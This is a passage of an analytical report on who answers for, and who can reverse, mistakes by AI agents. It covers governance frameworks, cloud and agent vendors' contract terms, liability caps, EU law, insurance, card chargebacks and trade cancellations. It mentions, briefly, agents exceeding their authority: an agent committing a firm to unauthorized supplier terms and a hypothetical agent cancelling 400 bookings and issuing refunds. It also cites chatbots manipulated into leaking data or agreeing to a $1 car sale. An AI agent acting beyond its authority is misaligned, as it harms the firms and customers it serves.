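One mistake can involve several components. In CoSAI's example, an attacker tricks a chatbot into revealing personal data, and four parties are accountable: the model provider for the model's weakness, the platform provider for isolating its customers from each other, the developer for the guardrails, and the deploying organization for classifying the data and having a response plan. In announcing the framework, CoSAI (2026) gives another example, in which an agent negotiating with suppliers commits a financial firm to terms the agent had no authority to accept. The platform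 provider is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's steps, the developer for its guardrails, and the firm for its business rules. CoSAI rightly wants the firm to settle, before deployment, who is responsible for such a failure. But somebody also has to persuade the supplier to release the firm from the deal, and that task doesn't fall under any of the components.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) proposes a single owner for the whole agent, which would fill this gap. The Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, already had a general AI framework that distributes 247 control objectives among cloud providers, model providers, orchestration providers, application providers and AI customers. Agent 3SRM adds an *Agent Owner*, who bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent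 actions". It also defines chains of accountability for when one agent hands work to another.

Suppose the rental agent passes its refunds to a second agent, run by another company. If accountability can't be delegated, the rental agent's owner still answers for the refunds; otherwise, accountability might pass to the second company, or to whichever company its agent called next. Keeping accountability with the owner suits agents well because they can hand over work in seconds, without anyone negotiating who answers for it.

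A single owner would also save time, because an Agent Owner known to the host in advance could approve a restore at once. This works only if a specific person holds the role and can be reached at any hour, since an "entity" may be a whole company. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency advises assigning accountability to a human, even when an agent makes decisions over many steps or several agents are involved.

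The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), takes an even simpler approach, holding that the organizations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. IMDA launched the framework in January and revised it in May and June, after feedback from more than 60 companies, without changing this principle. The framework is voluntary, but organizations are legally accountable for their agents whether or not they follow it, as Chan notes in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

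This is the best of the three positions for a harmed customer, who has one organization to contact. Finding the company at fault can be much harder, and the law firm Bristows warns that it may mean working out what each of many separate vendors did. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that it wasn't responsible because the chatbot was a separate entity. Air Canada lost, and the passenger was able to recover $812.02 without needing to know who had built the chatbot.

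The deploying organization can also keep the agent away from actions that are hard to undo. IMDA lists reversibility as a factor in choosing what to use an agent for, and notes that changes may be hard to reverse if they create an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. It suggests requiring human approval before an agent permanently deletes data, sends communications or makes payments. The rental agent would then have had to ask before issuing refunds or sending emails, giving the manager a good chance to notice that they concerned the wrong branches.

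One company in IMDA's framework, Dayos, sorts its internal IT requests this way. Its agent handles about 60% of them without an engineer, including password resets and requests for access, because Dayos considers these fully reversible. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. A reviewer checks a sample of the automatic actions biweekly. The scheme is sensible, but "fully reversible" overstates things a little. Dayos can withdraw access that its agent granted by mistake, but the employee will still know what they read in the meantime. And if biweekly means every two weeks, a mistake could be 14 days old when the reviewer finds it, and some backups may have expired by then.

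The three positions conflict less than they seem to, because a vendor can be accountable for a faulty tool while the rental firm answers to its customers and one of the firm's managers acts as Agent Owner. They do conflict over who is responsible for the agent's behavior as a whole. CoSAI shifts that responsibility to the vendor as autonomy increases, while IMDA leaves it with the deploying organization. For undoing an action, I side with IMDA and the Alliance, because the deploying organization is usually the only company with a relationship to all the others.

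The main objection to all three is that accountability doesn't give a company the power to restore anything. PocketOS was answerable to its customers under any of these positions, but it still had to wait for Railway.

Accountability might indirectly give a company the ability to undo its agent's actions, because a company that must answer for its agent has a reason to arrange access to backups before deploying it. IMDA encourages this by advising deployers to clarify each party's obligations in their contracts and, where gaps remain, to reconsider whether the risk is acceptable. But the provisions it singles out are security, performance guarantees and data protection, and a firm could negotiate all of those without discussing restoration. A small firm may also have little influence over a large host's terms, but it can limit the agent's access without anyone else's consent. For example,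 if the host won't promise to restore cancelled bookings, the firm can let the agent draft cancellations and have an employee make them.

### The rental firm's Saturday

The table covers the six steps of a correction in the rental case, assuming that the firm is the Agent Owner and that its vendor is both application developer and agentic provider.

| Step | Who has the job under CoSAI | Who answers under the Agent Owner idea | Who has the power |
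|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | The firm, which monitors the agent's use of tools | The firm | The firm, though customers may notice first |
| Stop the agent | The vendor builds the override, and the firm sets the policy for using it | The firm | The firm or the vendor |
| Find a copy of the bookings | Nobody | The firm | The host, or the firm if it kept an export |
| Restore the bookings | Nobody | The firm | The host, or the firm if it has an account that can write them back |
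| Compensate the customers | Nobody, as CoSAI leaves remedies to contracts and law | The firm | The firm, with help from the payment company and the customers' agreement |
| Reconcile old and new bookings | Nobody | The firm | The firm's branches, together with whoever can change the database |

CoSAI's assignments end once the agent has stopped. The Agent Owner has a duty at every step, so there is at least someone to start the response, but from the third step on the owner may have to contact another company. The owner can ask the host to do the work but remains accountable for it. If the host then restores Thursday's whole database and erases Saturday's walk-in rentals, the firm still has to answer to the people who rented those cars.

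CoSAI's framework becomes more useful on Monday, when the companies try to prevent a repeat. The model may have misread the manager's instruction, the vendor may have failed to cap the number of cancellations, and the firm may have been careless to let the agent make refunds without approval. Working out who was responsible for each fault could take weeks, and customers are due to collect their cars on Saturday, so the firm should start correcting the cancellations and refunds before anyone has agreed on who was at fault. It would help if the other companies could assist without appearing to admit liability.

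Suppose the Agent Owner reaches the host's engineer by 10 a.m. and asks for the 400 bookings back. The engineer has a copy and could start at once. But the host follows the usual cloud model, in which customers are responsible for backups, and its manager asks why it should spend a Saturday merging old bookings into a live database. AWS helped DataTalks.Club in a similar position, while Railway turned down the customer whose own command had deleted its tables. Only an existing promise to the firm or an applicable law could oblige the host to agree, since neither the Agent Owner's title nor CoSAI's framework does so.

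## What the contracts promise when an agent does damage

Most small firms accept the standard terms of their database host or agent vendor when they open an account, so public terms are a fair guide to the ones the rental firm would have on Saturday. Large customers can often negotiate better terms, but rarely publish them.

### What the standard terms have in common

Three of the companies compared here host other companies' software and data. Their terms are the customer agreement that AWS (2026) last updated in June, Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) and Vercel's *Terms of Service*. Anysphere makes Cursor, the coding agent in the PocketOS incident, and has since renamed it Grok Build. Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* covers business customers, and its *Terms of Service* cover people who sign up on their own. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include rules for its agents.

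| Terms | Version | Who must back up | Who answers for an agent's actions | Most the provider will pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | June 1, 2026 | The customer | The customer, for all activity in its account | 12 months' fees for the service involved |
| Railway, enterprise | January 29, 2026 | The customer | The customer, for all use of its access | 12 months' fees |
| Vercel | June 2026 | Both | The customer | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
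| Anysphere, business | No date shown | The customer | The customer, if it lets code run without review | 12 months' fees |
| Anysphere, self-serve | Probably August 13, 2026 | The customer should keep copies | The same | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI, service terms | November 13, 2026 | Not covered | The user | Set in a separate agreement |

The date for the self-serve terms comes from ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* (2026), a record of changes to the terms.

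AWS holds customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorized it, unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. This rule doesn't mention AI, but it is broad enough to cover an agent.

Vercel and OpenAI have written clauses specifically for agents. Under Vercel's June 2026 terms, customers agree to be "legally bound by the actions taken on your behalf" by AI. For Vercel's own AI, this covers only actions in line with the customer's settings, but there is no such limit for an outside agent that the customer has connected. A customer could therefore argue that it isn't bound when Vercel's AI ignores the customer's settings, but it would have a harder time arguing this about an outside agent. Vercel disclaims responsibility for the loss in both cases.

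Vercel's *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) gives the company's two reasons: customers choose the settings and the access, and Vercel cannot work out afterwards which actions a customer knew about. The second reason is good, because the rental firm's host would have seen only 400 valid requests.

OpenAI's clause covers "dots", its personal agents, and related features. The user is responsible for what these agents and features do and must supervise them in proportion to the possible consequences. If an agent makes a wrong payment, the user must promptly raise it with the bank or payment provider. No other clause in the terms listed in the table assigns anyone a step in correcting an agent's mistake.

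Under Anysphere's clause, Cursor may include a feature that runs the agent's code without anyone reviewing it, and a customer who turns it on accepts all the risks, including data loss. The clause doesn't assign those risks to customers who leave the feature off, but they must still evaluate whatever the agent suggests. GitLab's *AI Functionality Terms V3* also require customers to evaluate all AI output before relying on it, which is hard when the output is an action the agent has already taken.

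### Service credits do not bring data back

Many hosting contracts include a *service-level agreement*, a promise that the service will be available for a certain share of the month. If the provider misses the target, the customer gets a *service credit*, a discount on a later bill. The credit compensates the customer for downtime, but it doesn't oblige the provider to restore the customer's data.

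Railway's enterprise uptime target is 99.5%, which allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. If uptime falls below that, Railway credits the customer 10% of the monthly fee, rising to 25% below 98.5% and 100% below 95%. The customer has to notify Railway within 72 hours of discovering the outage, and the credit is the customer's only remedy for the downtime.

Railway's eight-hour outage in May 2026 would have lowered that month's availability to about 98.9%. Railway would have owed an enterprise customer paying $500 a month at most $50. The customer might have received nothing, because Railway's availability target excludes failures in outside services beyond its control, and Google Cloud had caused the outage.

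The rental firm would have no claim to a credit, because its host's database worked correctly all weekend and carried out every cancellation the agent requested.

Even a contract for a backup service can be about downtime. The service-level agreement for AWS Backup (AWS, 2022) commits AWS to commercially reasonable efforts to keep the service available for a set percentage of each month. The service could meet that target even if the backup a customer needed had expired.

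None of the terms in the table requires a company to restore data that a customer's own agent has changed or deleted. Vercel comes closest, since it regularly backs up customers' content, but it doesn't promise to restore anything from the backups. Railway promises reasonable safeguards against accidental alteration of customers' data. If it fails to provide them and doesn't fix the problem or offer an acceptable plan within 30 days, the customer's only remedy is to end the contract. Under its business agreement, Anysphere has no obligation to recover the data customers submit to its service.

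Support clauses are not much more helpful. Railway's enterprise customers can contact its support center at any hour, but Railway promises only reasonable efforts to respond to defects in its service as promptly as possible, with no fixed deadline. Vercel's general terms allow it to provide support but don't require it to, and they limit any support to business hours, so a customer with a problem on a Saturday might have to wait until Monday. The one-hour response that DataTalks.Club bought from AWS was better, but AWS didn't promise a restore. CoSAI wants platform providers to set service levels that limit how much time they add to an incident response, which would at least give customers a number to plan with.

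If the rental firm's host rents its servers from AWS, the firm may not be able to get support from AWS. AWS provides none to its customers' users unless a separate agreement requires it to.

Railway's enterprise agreement replaces all earlier written or oral statements on the same subject, so a customer would find it difficult to rely on statements made elsewhere, such as Railway's blog post about its disaster backups. Customers have slightly more protection for the 48-hour delay before Railway erases a deleted volume. Railway may change its service, but not in ways that materially limit what the customer gets, so a customer could at least object if Railway removed the delay.

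### Suspension and leaving

A provider can usually suspend an account that threatens its systems. AWS may do so as soon as it gives notice, if it reasonably decides that a customer's use is a security risk, could harm other customers or could be fraudulent. An agent that suddenly issues hundreds of refunds or deletes many records could look like all three. Suspension, like revoking credentials, can lock out the staff who need to repair the damage. AWS customers must also keep paying the fees they incur during the suspension. Railway accepts no liability for data lost through a suspension, but it promises reasonable efforts to restore access once the problem is solved.

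If the firm decides to leave its host after a dispute over the bookings, it needs to retrieve its data first. The main text of Railway's enterprise agreement sets no period for this, and Vercel may delete everything when an account ends. Anysphere's business customers have 30 days to download what they submitted, and Anysphere deletes it on the 31st day.

AWS also leaves the data in place for 30 days, but the customer can retrieve it only after paying everything it owes, and the promise doesn't apply if AWS ended the contract for cause. Withholding payment from an unhelpful host is therefore a bad tactic, at least until the customer has exported its data.

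### A $300,000 loss and a $6,000 limit

Suppose the rental firm pays its agent vendor $500 a month, and the cancelled weekend costs the firm $300,000. If the vendor's contract has a *liability cap* of twelve months' fees, the most the firm can recover is

12 × $500 = $6,000

or 2% of the loss. Under a six-month cap like Vercel's, it would be $3,000. Caps of this kind count only fees for the period before the incident, so a firm that had made three payments would be limited to $1,500 even under the twelve-month cap. To have the whole loss within the twelve-month cap, it would need to pay the vendor $25,000 a month.

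The firm may not get even the $6,000, because the cap is only an upper limit. To recover anything, the firm must first show that the vendor broke the contract or is liable for some other reason. Anysphere promises business customers that its service will perform substantially as its documentation describes. A firm with a similar contract could argue that an agent that cancels bookings at the wrong branches breaks that promise. The vendor would probably reply that its documentation warns that the agent can make mistakes.

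The provider also won't pay the firm anything for *excluded losses*. The breakdown of the $300,000 below is invented, but the exclusions come from the terms of AWS, Railway and Vercel and from Anysphere's business agreement.

| Part of the loss | Amount | Who excludes it by name |
|---|---|---|
| Lost rental income | $160,000 | All four |
| Replacement cars from competitors | $90,000 | Railway and Vercel |
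| Payments to stranded customers | $30,000 | Nobody, though a court might treat them as an indirect loss, which all four exclude |
| Rebuilding the booking records | $20,000 | Railway and Vercel, with Anysphere excluding loss of data |

Exclusions like Railway's might leave little or nothing for the cap to limit. Railway's exclusions and cap do not apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct. In the same cases, Anysphere lifts its business cap but keeps its exclusions. These exceptions would help a firm whose vendor had knowingly released a dangerous update, but they are unlikely to cover an ordinary misreading of a manager's instruction.

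An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's costs, often when an outsider brings a claim. AWS, Railway, Anysphere and OpenAI all offer at least some business customers an indemnity for intellectual property claims. It could help the rental firm if a programmer sued over copied code, but not if a customer sued over a missing car.

Customers also indemnify providers, and these indemnities can be much broader. An AWS customer must defend AWS against outsiders' claims about the customer's use of the service, including anything that happens in its account, and the liability cap doesn't apply to these payments. Vercel's cap has exceptions for the customer's breaches and indemnities, so as the clause is worded, only the customer can owe more than the cap. If an agent makes a mistake, a firm could owe its host's legal costs without limit while being able to claim little from the host.

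Enforcing any of these terms takes time. Anysphere's business customers must try to settle a dispute for up to 45 days before they sue, and Vercel's must try for 60 days before arbitration. Both companies' terms allow requests for an urgent court order instead, but the court would need an existing duty to enforce, and neither company has promised to restore the data.

### Why separate contracts leave the loss with one firm

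The rental firm has contracts with its agent vendor, its database host and its payment company, but probably not with the company that makes the model. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* let a customer build products for its own users, and OpenAI offers a similar right. Here the customer is the vendor, and the rental firm is a user of the vendor's product. The vendor may get the model through a cloud company, which can add another set of terms. For example, AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* includes Anthropic's terms for customers who use its models through AWS.

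A vendor's contract can also protect its suppliers. The warranty disclaimer in Anysphere's business agreement covers its model and cloud suppliers, and GitLab takes no responsibility for the accuracy of outside providers' models. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* is more helpful to customers because OpenAI remains liable for its data-processing subcontractors, but only within the limits of the main agreement.

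Suppose the rental firm pays $500 a month to the vendor, $300 to the host and $200 to the payment company, and each contract has a twelve-month cap. The firm's maximum recovery from all three is

12 × ($500 + $300 + $200) = $12,000

The firm would therefore bear at least $288,000 of the loss, even if all three companies broke their contracts and none of the exclusions applied.

All the suppliers may well have kept their contracts, even though 400 customers have no cars. The host carried out valid commands, the payment company sent the refunds it was asked to send, and the vendor warned that its agent could make mistakes. CoSAI warns that isolated contracts create "operational blind spots" when an application relies on several suppliers. The rental firm also faces a financial gap, because it owes its customers the full service while its suppliers owe it much less.

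The cap also limits what the vendor can claim from the model provider. If the vendor owes the firm at most $6,000, it has little to claim beyond that amount and its own costs. The model provider might never learn that its model's mistake cost someone $300,000.

### The case for and against caps

Anysphere states in its self-serve terms that it would not offer the service on those terms without the limits on liability. Without such limits, one faulty update could leave a vendor owing far more than it earns. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers who each pay $500 a month, for revenue of $6 million a year. If a faulty update makes its agent cause each customer a $300,000 loss, the total is $300 million, or 50 years of revenue. With a cap of twelve months' fees, the vendor would owe at most $6 million. It might still fail, but it could estimate its exposure and perhaps insure it.

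The vendor also has little control over the size of the loss. The same mistake might cost one customer $300 and another $300,000, depending on the season, the access they gave the agent and whether they kept backups. If the vendor charged both $500, the careful customer would in effect be paying for the careless one's losses.

Customers can argue that full compensation would add little to their bills. If one customer in 1,000 has a $300,000 loss each year, and the losses are independent, full compensation would cost an average of $300 per customer a year, or $25 a month. Many customers would gladly pay that 5% increase. The vendor is also the only company that can fix the agent, and a $6,000 limit gives it little financial reason to spend much on preventing a $300,000 loss. Small customers usually can't negotiate the clause.

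Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether agents fail one customer at a time or many at once. The vendors' worry is reasonable, since hundreds of firms may run the same agent on the same model. A small vendor would find it hard to offer unlimited damages.

The same argument is much weaker against a duty to restore. The host's engineers might need a few hours to restore the 400 bookings, regardless of whether the weekend is worth $3,000 or $300,000 to the firm, and the host could charge for those hours. The host's cost would grow mainly with the number of customers who needed help at the same time, as it did when Atlassian had to restore hundreds of sites. A provider can sensibly cap damages and still promise to help with a restore.

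### European laws that require help

Contracts are not the only source of duties, and three European Union laws bear on recovery. None of them was written for agents.

The *Digital Operational Resilience Act* (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment institutions and most other financial firms. Article 12 requires them to have and test backup and restoration procedures. Under Article 30, their contracts with technology providers must require the provider to help when an incident related to its service occurs, free or at a price set in advance. The contracts must also provide for the access, recovery and return of data if the provider becomes insolvent or closes down, or if the contract ends.

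The rental firm is owed no such help, and setting the price in advance removes one argument that could delay a restore. But it's less clear whether DORA covers an agent's mistake. The law defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. A bank whose agent wrongly closed 400 accounts could say that the data had lost its integrity. Its provider could reply that every system had worked as designed. A bank should therefore name agents' mistakes in the contract rather than rely on the definition.

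DORA does not directly help the rental firm, because it is not a financial firm. DORA may cover the rental firm's payment company, but then that company's suppliers owe help to the payment company rather than the rental firm.

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR) applies much more widely, covering most organizations that handle the personal data of people in the EU. Article 32 applies to the *controller*, which decides why and how to use the data, and the *processor*, which handles it on the controller's behalf. Where appropriate to the risk, both must be able to restore access to personal data promptly after a physical or technical incident. Under Article 28, their contract must require the processor to help the controller meet its security duties.

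Under the GDPR, a rental firm operating in the EU is the controller of its booking records, and the database host is normally its processor. After a deletion like the one at PocketOS, the firm would have a good argument that the host must help. The 400 cancellations are a harder case because the database still holds the customers' names and dates, and only the status of each booking is wrong. The GDPR's requirements also depend on risk and cost, so a host could argue that backups run by its customer were enough. The GDPR is still probably the rental firm's best legal argument, and a host does not fully answer it by citing its terms of service.

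A liability cap between the firm and its host doesn't limit what people whose data is in the records can claim. Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone harmed by a breach of the regulation a right to compensation from the controller or processor responsible. A customer whose car booking was cancelled would still have to show that somebody had broken data protection law, which the cancellation alone doesn't prove.

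The *Data Act*, which has applied since September 2025, covers cloud and similar services offered to customers in the EU. Under Article 25, a customer can switch providers with at most two months' notice. The provider normally has 30 days to complete the move, and must then give the customer at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. This is better than several of the standard terms above. It helps a firm leave a bad host, but the firm would mostly get its data as it stands, with 400 bookings marked as cancelled. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the switching rules for some custom-made services and for smaller providers with older contracts, so a firm should check the current text before relying on them.

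The Data Act may also weaken some liability clauses. Under Article 13, an unfair term about data that one business imposes on another isn't binding, and a term that excludes liability for gross negligence counts as unfair. It is uncertain how far this applies to a cloud host's standard terms. Three days before the law began to apply, AWS revised its indemnity and liability clauses to refer to legal limits, with further changes for customers in the EU. AWS's *Recent Changes* describes this as part of making its services simpler to use and doesn't mention the Data Act.

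### Insurance

A firm that can't recover a loss from its suppliers may try to insure against it. An ordinary general liability policy is poorly suited to this because it mainly covers injuries and damage to physical property. It may also exclude generative AI, since Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for it from January 2026. Cyber insurance is closer to what the rental firm needs, but policies often cover only losses from a security failure or a system outage, and the agent caused neither.

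Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. The same year, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched insurance for agents, tied to audits against its own safety standard. Most importantly, the rental firm should ask whether such a policy covers mistakes an agent makes while acting within its permissions. It should also ask whether the policy pays for emergency recovery work, because a payment months later could cover the lost income but would not get Saturday's customers their cars.

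## Payments, orders and messages that reach outsiders

By Saturday morning the rental firm's agent has refunded 400 customers and emailed them all. Restoring the database would not reverse the refunds or recall the emails. The firm could set each record back to "paid", but the record would then be wrong because the customer has been refunded.

The firm can get back something that a counterparty has received only if the counterparty agrees or a rule compels the counterparty or its bank to return it. Card networks, stock exchanges and courts all have such rules, which differ a lot in who can use them and for how long.

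### How a card chargeback works

A *chargeback* reverses a card payment at the cardholder's request. Suppose a customer's personal shopping agent books a van from the rental firm for the wrong weekend, and the firm refuses a refund. The dispute then goes roughly like this:

1. The customer disputes the charge with the bank that issued the card, the *issuer*. Visa and Mastercard generally allow 120 days from the payment or, for some complaints, from the date when the customer expected the service.
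2. The issuer chooses a category, such as fraud or a complaint about the service, and usually credits the customer while the case is open.
3. The card network passes the dispute to the rental firm's bank, the *acquirer*, which takes the money from the firm and often adds a fee.
4. The firm accepts the loss or sends evidence that the charge was valid, normally within a few weeks.
5. If the issuer rejects the evidence, the two banks can ask the card network to decide.

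The company that sold the shopping agent has no part in the payment dispute. In an online sale, the merchant bears the loss unless it wins the dispute or the payment was authenticated in a way that makes the card issuer liable for fraud, according to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026). Chargeflow sells chargeback services to merchants, so it has an interest in alarming them, but law firms describe the merchant's position similarly.

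Which company loses money on a wrong booking can depend on how the customer describes the problem. If the customer claims not to have authorized the payment, the issuer treats it as fraud and may have to bear the loss. If the customer accepts that the agent made the booking but complains about the dates, it is a consumer dispute, and the rental firm has to show that the booking matched the instructions and its own listing.

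US law also treats debit and credit cards differently. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that under Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers, a payment normally counts as authorized if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent did something the consumer never intended. Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which also lets consumers dispute charges for goods or services that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. A credit card is therefore probably the better choice for a consumer who wants some protection from an agent's mistakes.

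The law firm Goodwin considers the position between customers and banks largely settled, but another firm, FBT Gibbons, is less sure. Regulation E refers to "actual authority", and a consumer could argue that general permission to shop did not include authority for a particular purchase.

Neither regulation helps the rental firm if its own agent pays the wrong supplier from a business account. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to accept the payment even if it was unauthorized.

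### Bank transfers and stablecoins

Chargebacks work because the banks and the merchant accepted the card network's rules before the sale. Instant bank transfers have no equivalent of the chargeback. In the United States, payments over the two main instant systems, FedNow and RTP, are final within seconds. The sender's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but the recipient's bank can refuse. British banks must reimburse many people whom fraudsters trick into making a transfer, but that rule would not cover an agent that pays a genuine supplier twice.

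The sender can still sue, because people who receive money by mistake often have to give it back. But a lawsuit can be slow, and few firms could afford a long one over the price of a van. In August 2020 Citibank mistakenly sent almost $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, and some of them kept about $500 million on the grounds that Revlon owed it to them. A trial court sided with the lenders, and Citibank won on appeal only in September 2022.

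*Stablecoins*, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, can be even harder to recover. FBT Gibbons cites x402, a Coinbase protocol that lets an agent pay a website automatically in stablecoins. The payment settles at once, and neither side has a right to reverse it. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but they usually do so only for a court or a government body.

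| Payment | Who can start a reversal | Who decides | Deadline | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The cardholder | The issuer, then the card network | Usually 120 days | The merchant |
| Instant bank transfer | The sender, through their bank | The recipient and their bank, or a court | No general right to a return | The sender |
| Stablecoin | Nobody has a right to one | The recipient, or the issuer in exceptional cases | None | The sender |

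Paying by card is safest for someone whose agent might make a mistake. Merchants bear the cost, though they may have done exactly what the agent asked.

### What the agent payment schemes add

In the hardest disputes, the agent is genuine, the card is valid and the merchant acted in good faith, but the customer didn't want the purchase. FBT Gibbons calls these purchases "misauthorized". No single party has all the evidence, because the customer remembers the instruction, the agent's vendor has the settings, the merchant has the order and the bank has the payment record.

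Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is intended to help investigators reconstruct what happened in a disputed purchase. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a version in which the merchant first signs the exact basket. The user then signs a *mandate*, which contains a short code calculated from that basket. If the user is absent, the agent can sign instead, within limits the user signed earlier. In a dispute, an investigator recalculates the code to check that nobody has altered the basket, and compares the purchase with the limits.

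The documentation for the first version of AP2 gives the example of an agent that picks blue shoes instead of red. If the user approved the final basket, their signature is evidence against them. If the agent bought the shoes on its own and the user's signed instructions specified red, those instructions show the agent's mistake. But each payment network decides who pays, and the newer version of AP2 does not cover dispute resolution.

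Signed limits also cover only what the user thought to specify. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a flight within all the user's limits but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck the bags and catch a connection. An article in Fortune (2026) recommends keeping the user's original words alongside the limits, so that investigators can tell whether the software translated them badly. Those words would help if the user had asked for a long connection, but not if the user had never mentioned connection times.

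Visa has had explicit rules for agents since April 2026. According to Chargeflow, the October edition of the rules makes cardholders responsible for a registered agent provider's actions as if they had made the payment themselves. It sets no special procedure for disputes, so the ordinary categories still apply, and it is unclear how much weight an issuer should give to the new rule. The AI company TinyFish reports that in July, agents bought from four European merchants using cards from more than 30 issuers. It found no dispute code for agents in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides.

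Mastercard's public processing rules don't mention agents. Its Agent Pay program gives registered agents their own card tokens and records what the buyer meant to buy, which is useful evidence but doesn't determine who pays.

OpenAI relies more on prevention. Its ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026 for some US subscribers, requires the user to approve each purchase with a check such as Face ID, and to approve it again if a key detail changes. According to Chargeflow's summary of the Wallet's terms, the merchant handles refunds and chargebacks, and OpenAI neither decides nor pays for them unless the law requires it.

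American Express plans to cover the cost of an agent's mistake. Under the company's terms, set out in *The next generation of commerce*, the agent must be registered and must have sent American Express the purchase instructions the customer approved. After a mistake, the customer first tries to return the goods, and American Express then covers the charge and other reasonable direct costs. It may refuse claims based on instructions such as "best" or "really nice", because nobody can verify them. The protection has not started, and the terms cover only US credit cards that American Express itself issues.

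None of these schemes makes the agent's vendor pay. A New York enforcement attorney argued that the vendor should pay when its software exceeds the consumer's instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). This seems right for clear violations, since the vendor can improve the agent and the merchant can't see the instructions. Large merchants can negotiate for the vendor or platform to take on the risk, as Goodwin notes, but a small rental firm probably can't.

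### How stock exchanges cancel trades

US stock exchanges can cancel a completed trade even if one side objects. Under their rules, a trade is *clearly erroneous* if it contains an obvious error, for example in the price or the number of shares. A trading firm normally has 30 minutes after the trade to request a review. An exchange official then compares the trade's price with a reference price, usually the last sale price before the trade. Either side can appeal the decision.

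In normal trading hours, an exchange official can cancel a trade only if its price differs from the reference price by at least 10% for shares up to $25, 5% for shares above $25 and up to $50, and 3% for more expensive ones. Suppose the reference price is $40. If a faulty program sells at $37, the difference is 7.5% and the official can cancel the trade. If it sells at $38.50, the difference is only 3.75%, so the trade stands even if everyone agrees that it was a mistake. Exchanges now also use price bands that block most extreme trades in normal hours, so cancellation matters mainly for trades that the bands don't cover.

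Limits on cancelling mistaken trades can be harsh. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent a large number of unintended orders over about 45 minutes. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved by at least 30%, the threshold for cancelling trades when an error affects many stocks at once. Knight had to keep its other trades and lost more than $460 million. But the people on the other side had traded in good faith, and they could rely on their trades because the exchange had published the limits in advance.

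### When the law lets someone out of a deal

Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, reversed trades without a rule like this. In April 2017 a fault cut its software off from outside prices, and few offers to trade remained on the platform. The trading firm B2C2's program was offering the cryptocurrency ether at its fallback price of about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software, which was automatically closing some other customers' positions, bought ether for them at that price. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades.

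In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held by four to one that Quoine broke its contract with B2C2 by reversing B2C2's trades, because Quoine's own terms made completed orders irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake that B2C2 had exploited. Since no person had made the trades, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not known that anyone would buy at those prices by mistake, so the argument failed. The dissenting judge thought any reasonable trader who saw the prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

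Quoine was technically able to undo the trades but had no right to. A marketplace or database host that can reverse other people's transactions should therefore check that its terms allow it before doing so.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024 that takes an approach closer to the dissent. The model law normally treats an automated system's actions as those of the party that uses the system. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. The model law has force only in countries that enact it.

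CoSAI mentions a case in which a customer got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. Under the model law, the dealership would have an easy defense, because the customer must have known that it did not expect the chatbot to agree to that price. The rental firm's defense would be much weaker, because its 400 customers received ordinary cancellation emails and had no reason to doubt them.

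*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot case mentioned earlier, supports the same conclusion. The chatbot told the passenger that he could claim the bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket, but another page on the airline's website ruled out claims after travel. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held that he could reasonably rely on the chatbot and did not have to check one part of the website against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but a rental customer who read the firm's email and booked elsewhere could make much the same argument, and the firm would struggle to hold them to the old booking.

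Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini lists among the laws relevant to agents' payments. Section 10 lets a person avoid the effect of a mistake they made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the mistake promptly, return anything received, and not have benefited from it. A customer who typed the wrong date into the rental firm's booking agent and had no chance to check it could use this rule.

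The rental firm can't use it for the cancellations, because its own agent made the mistake. Another part of section 10 is more useful to businesses. If two parties have agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it. Suppose a car supplier has agreed to confirm any order for more than 20 cars, and the rental firm's agent orders 200 by mistake. If the firm followed the procedure and the supplier never asked for confirmation, the firm could get out of the order. Most other mistakes are governed by the ordinary law of mistake and the contract's terms.

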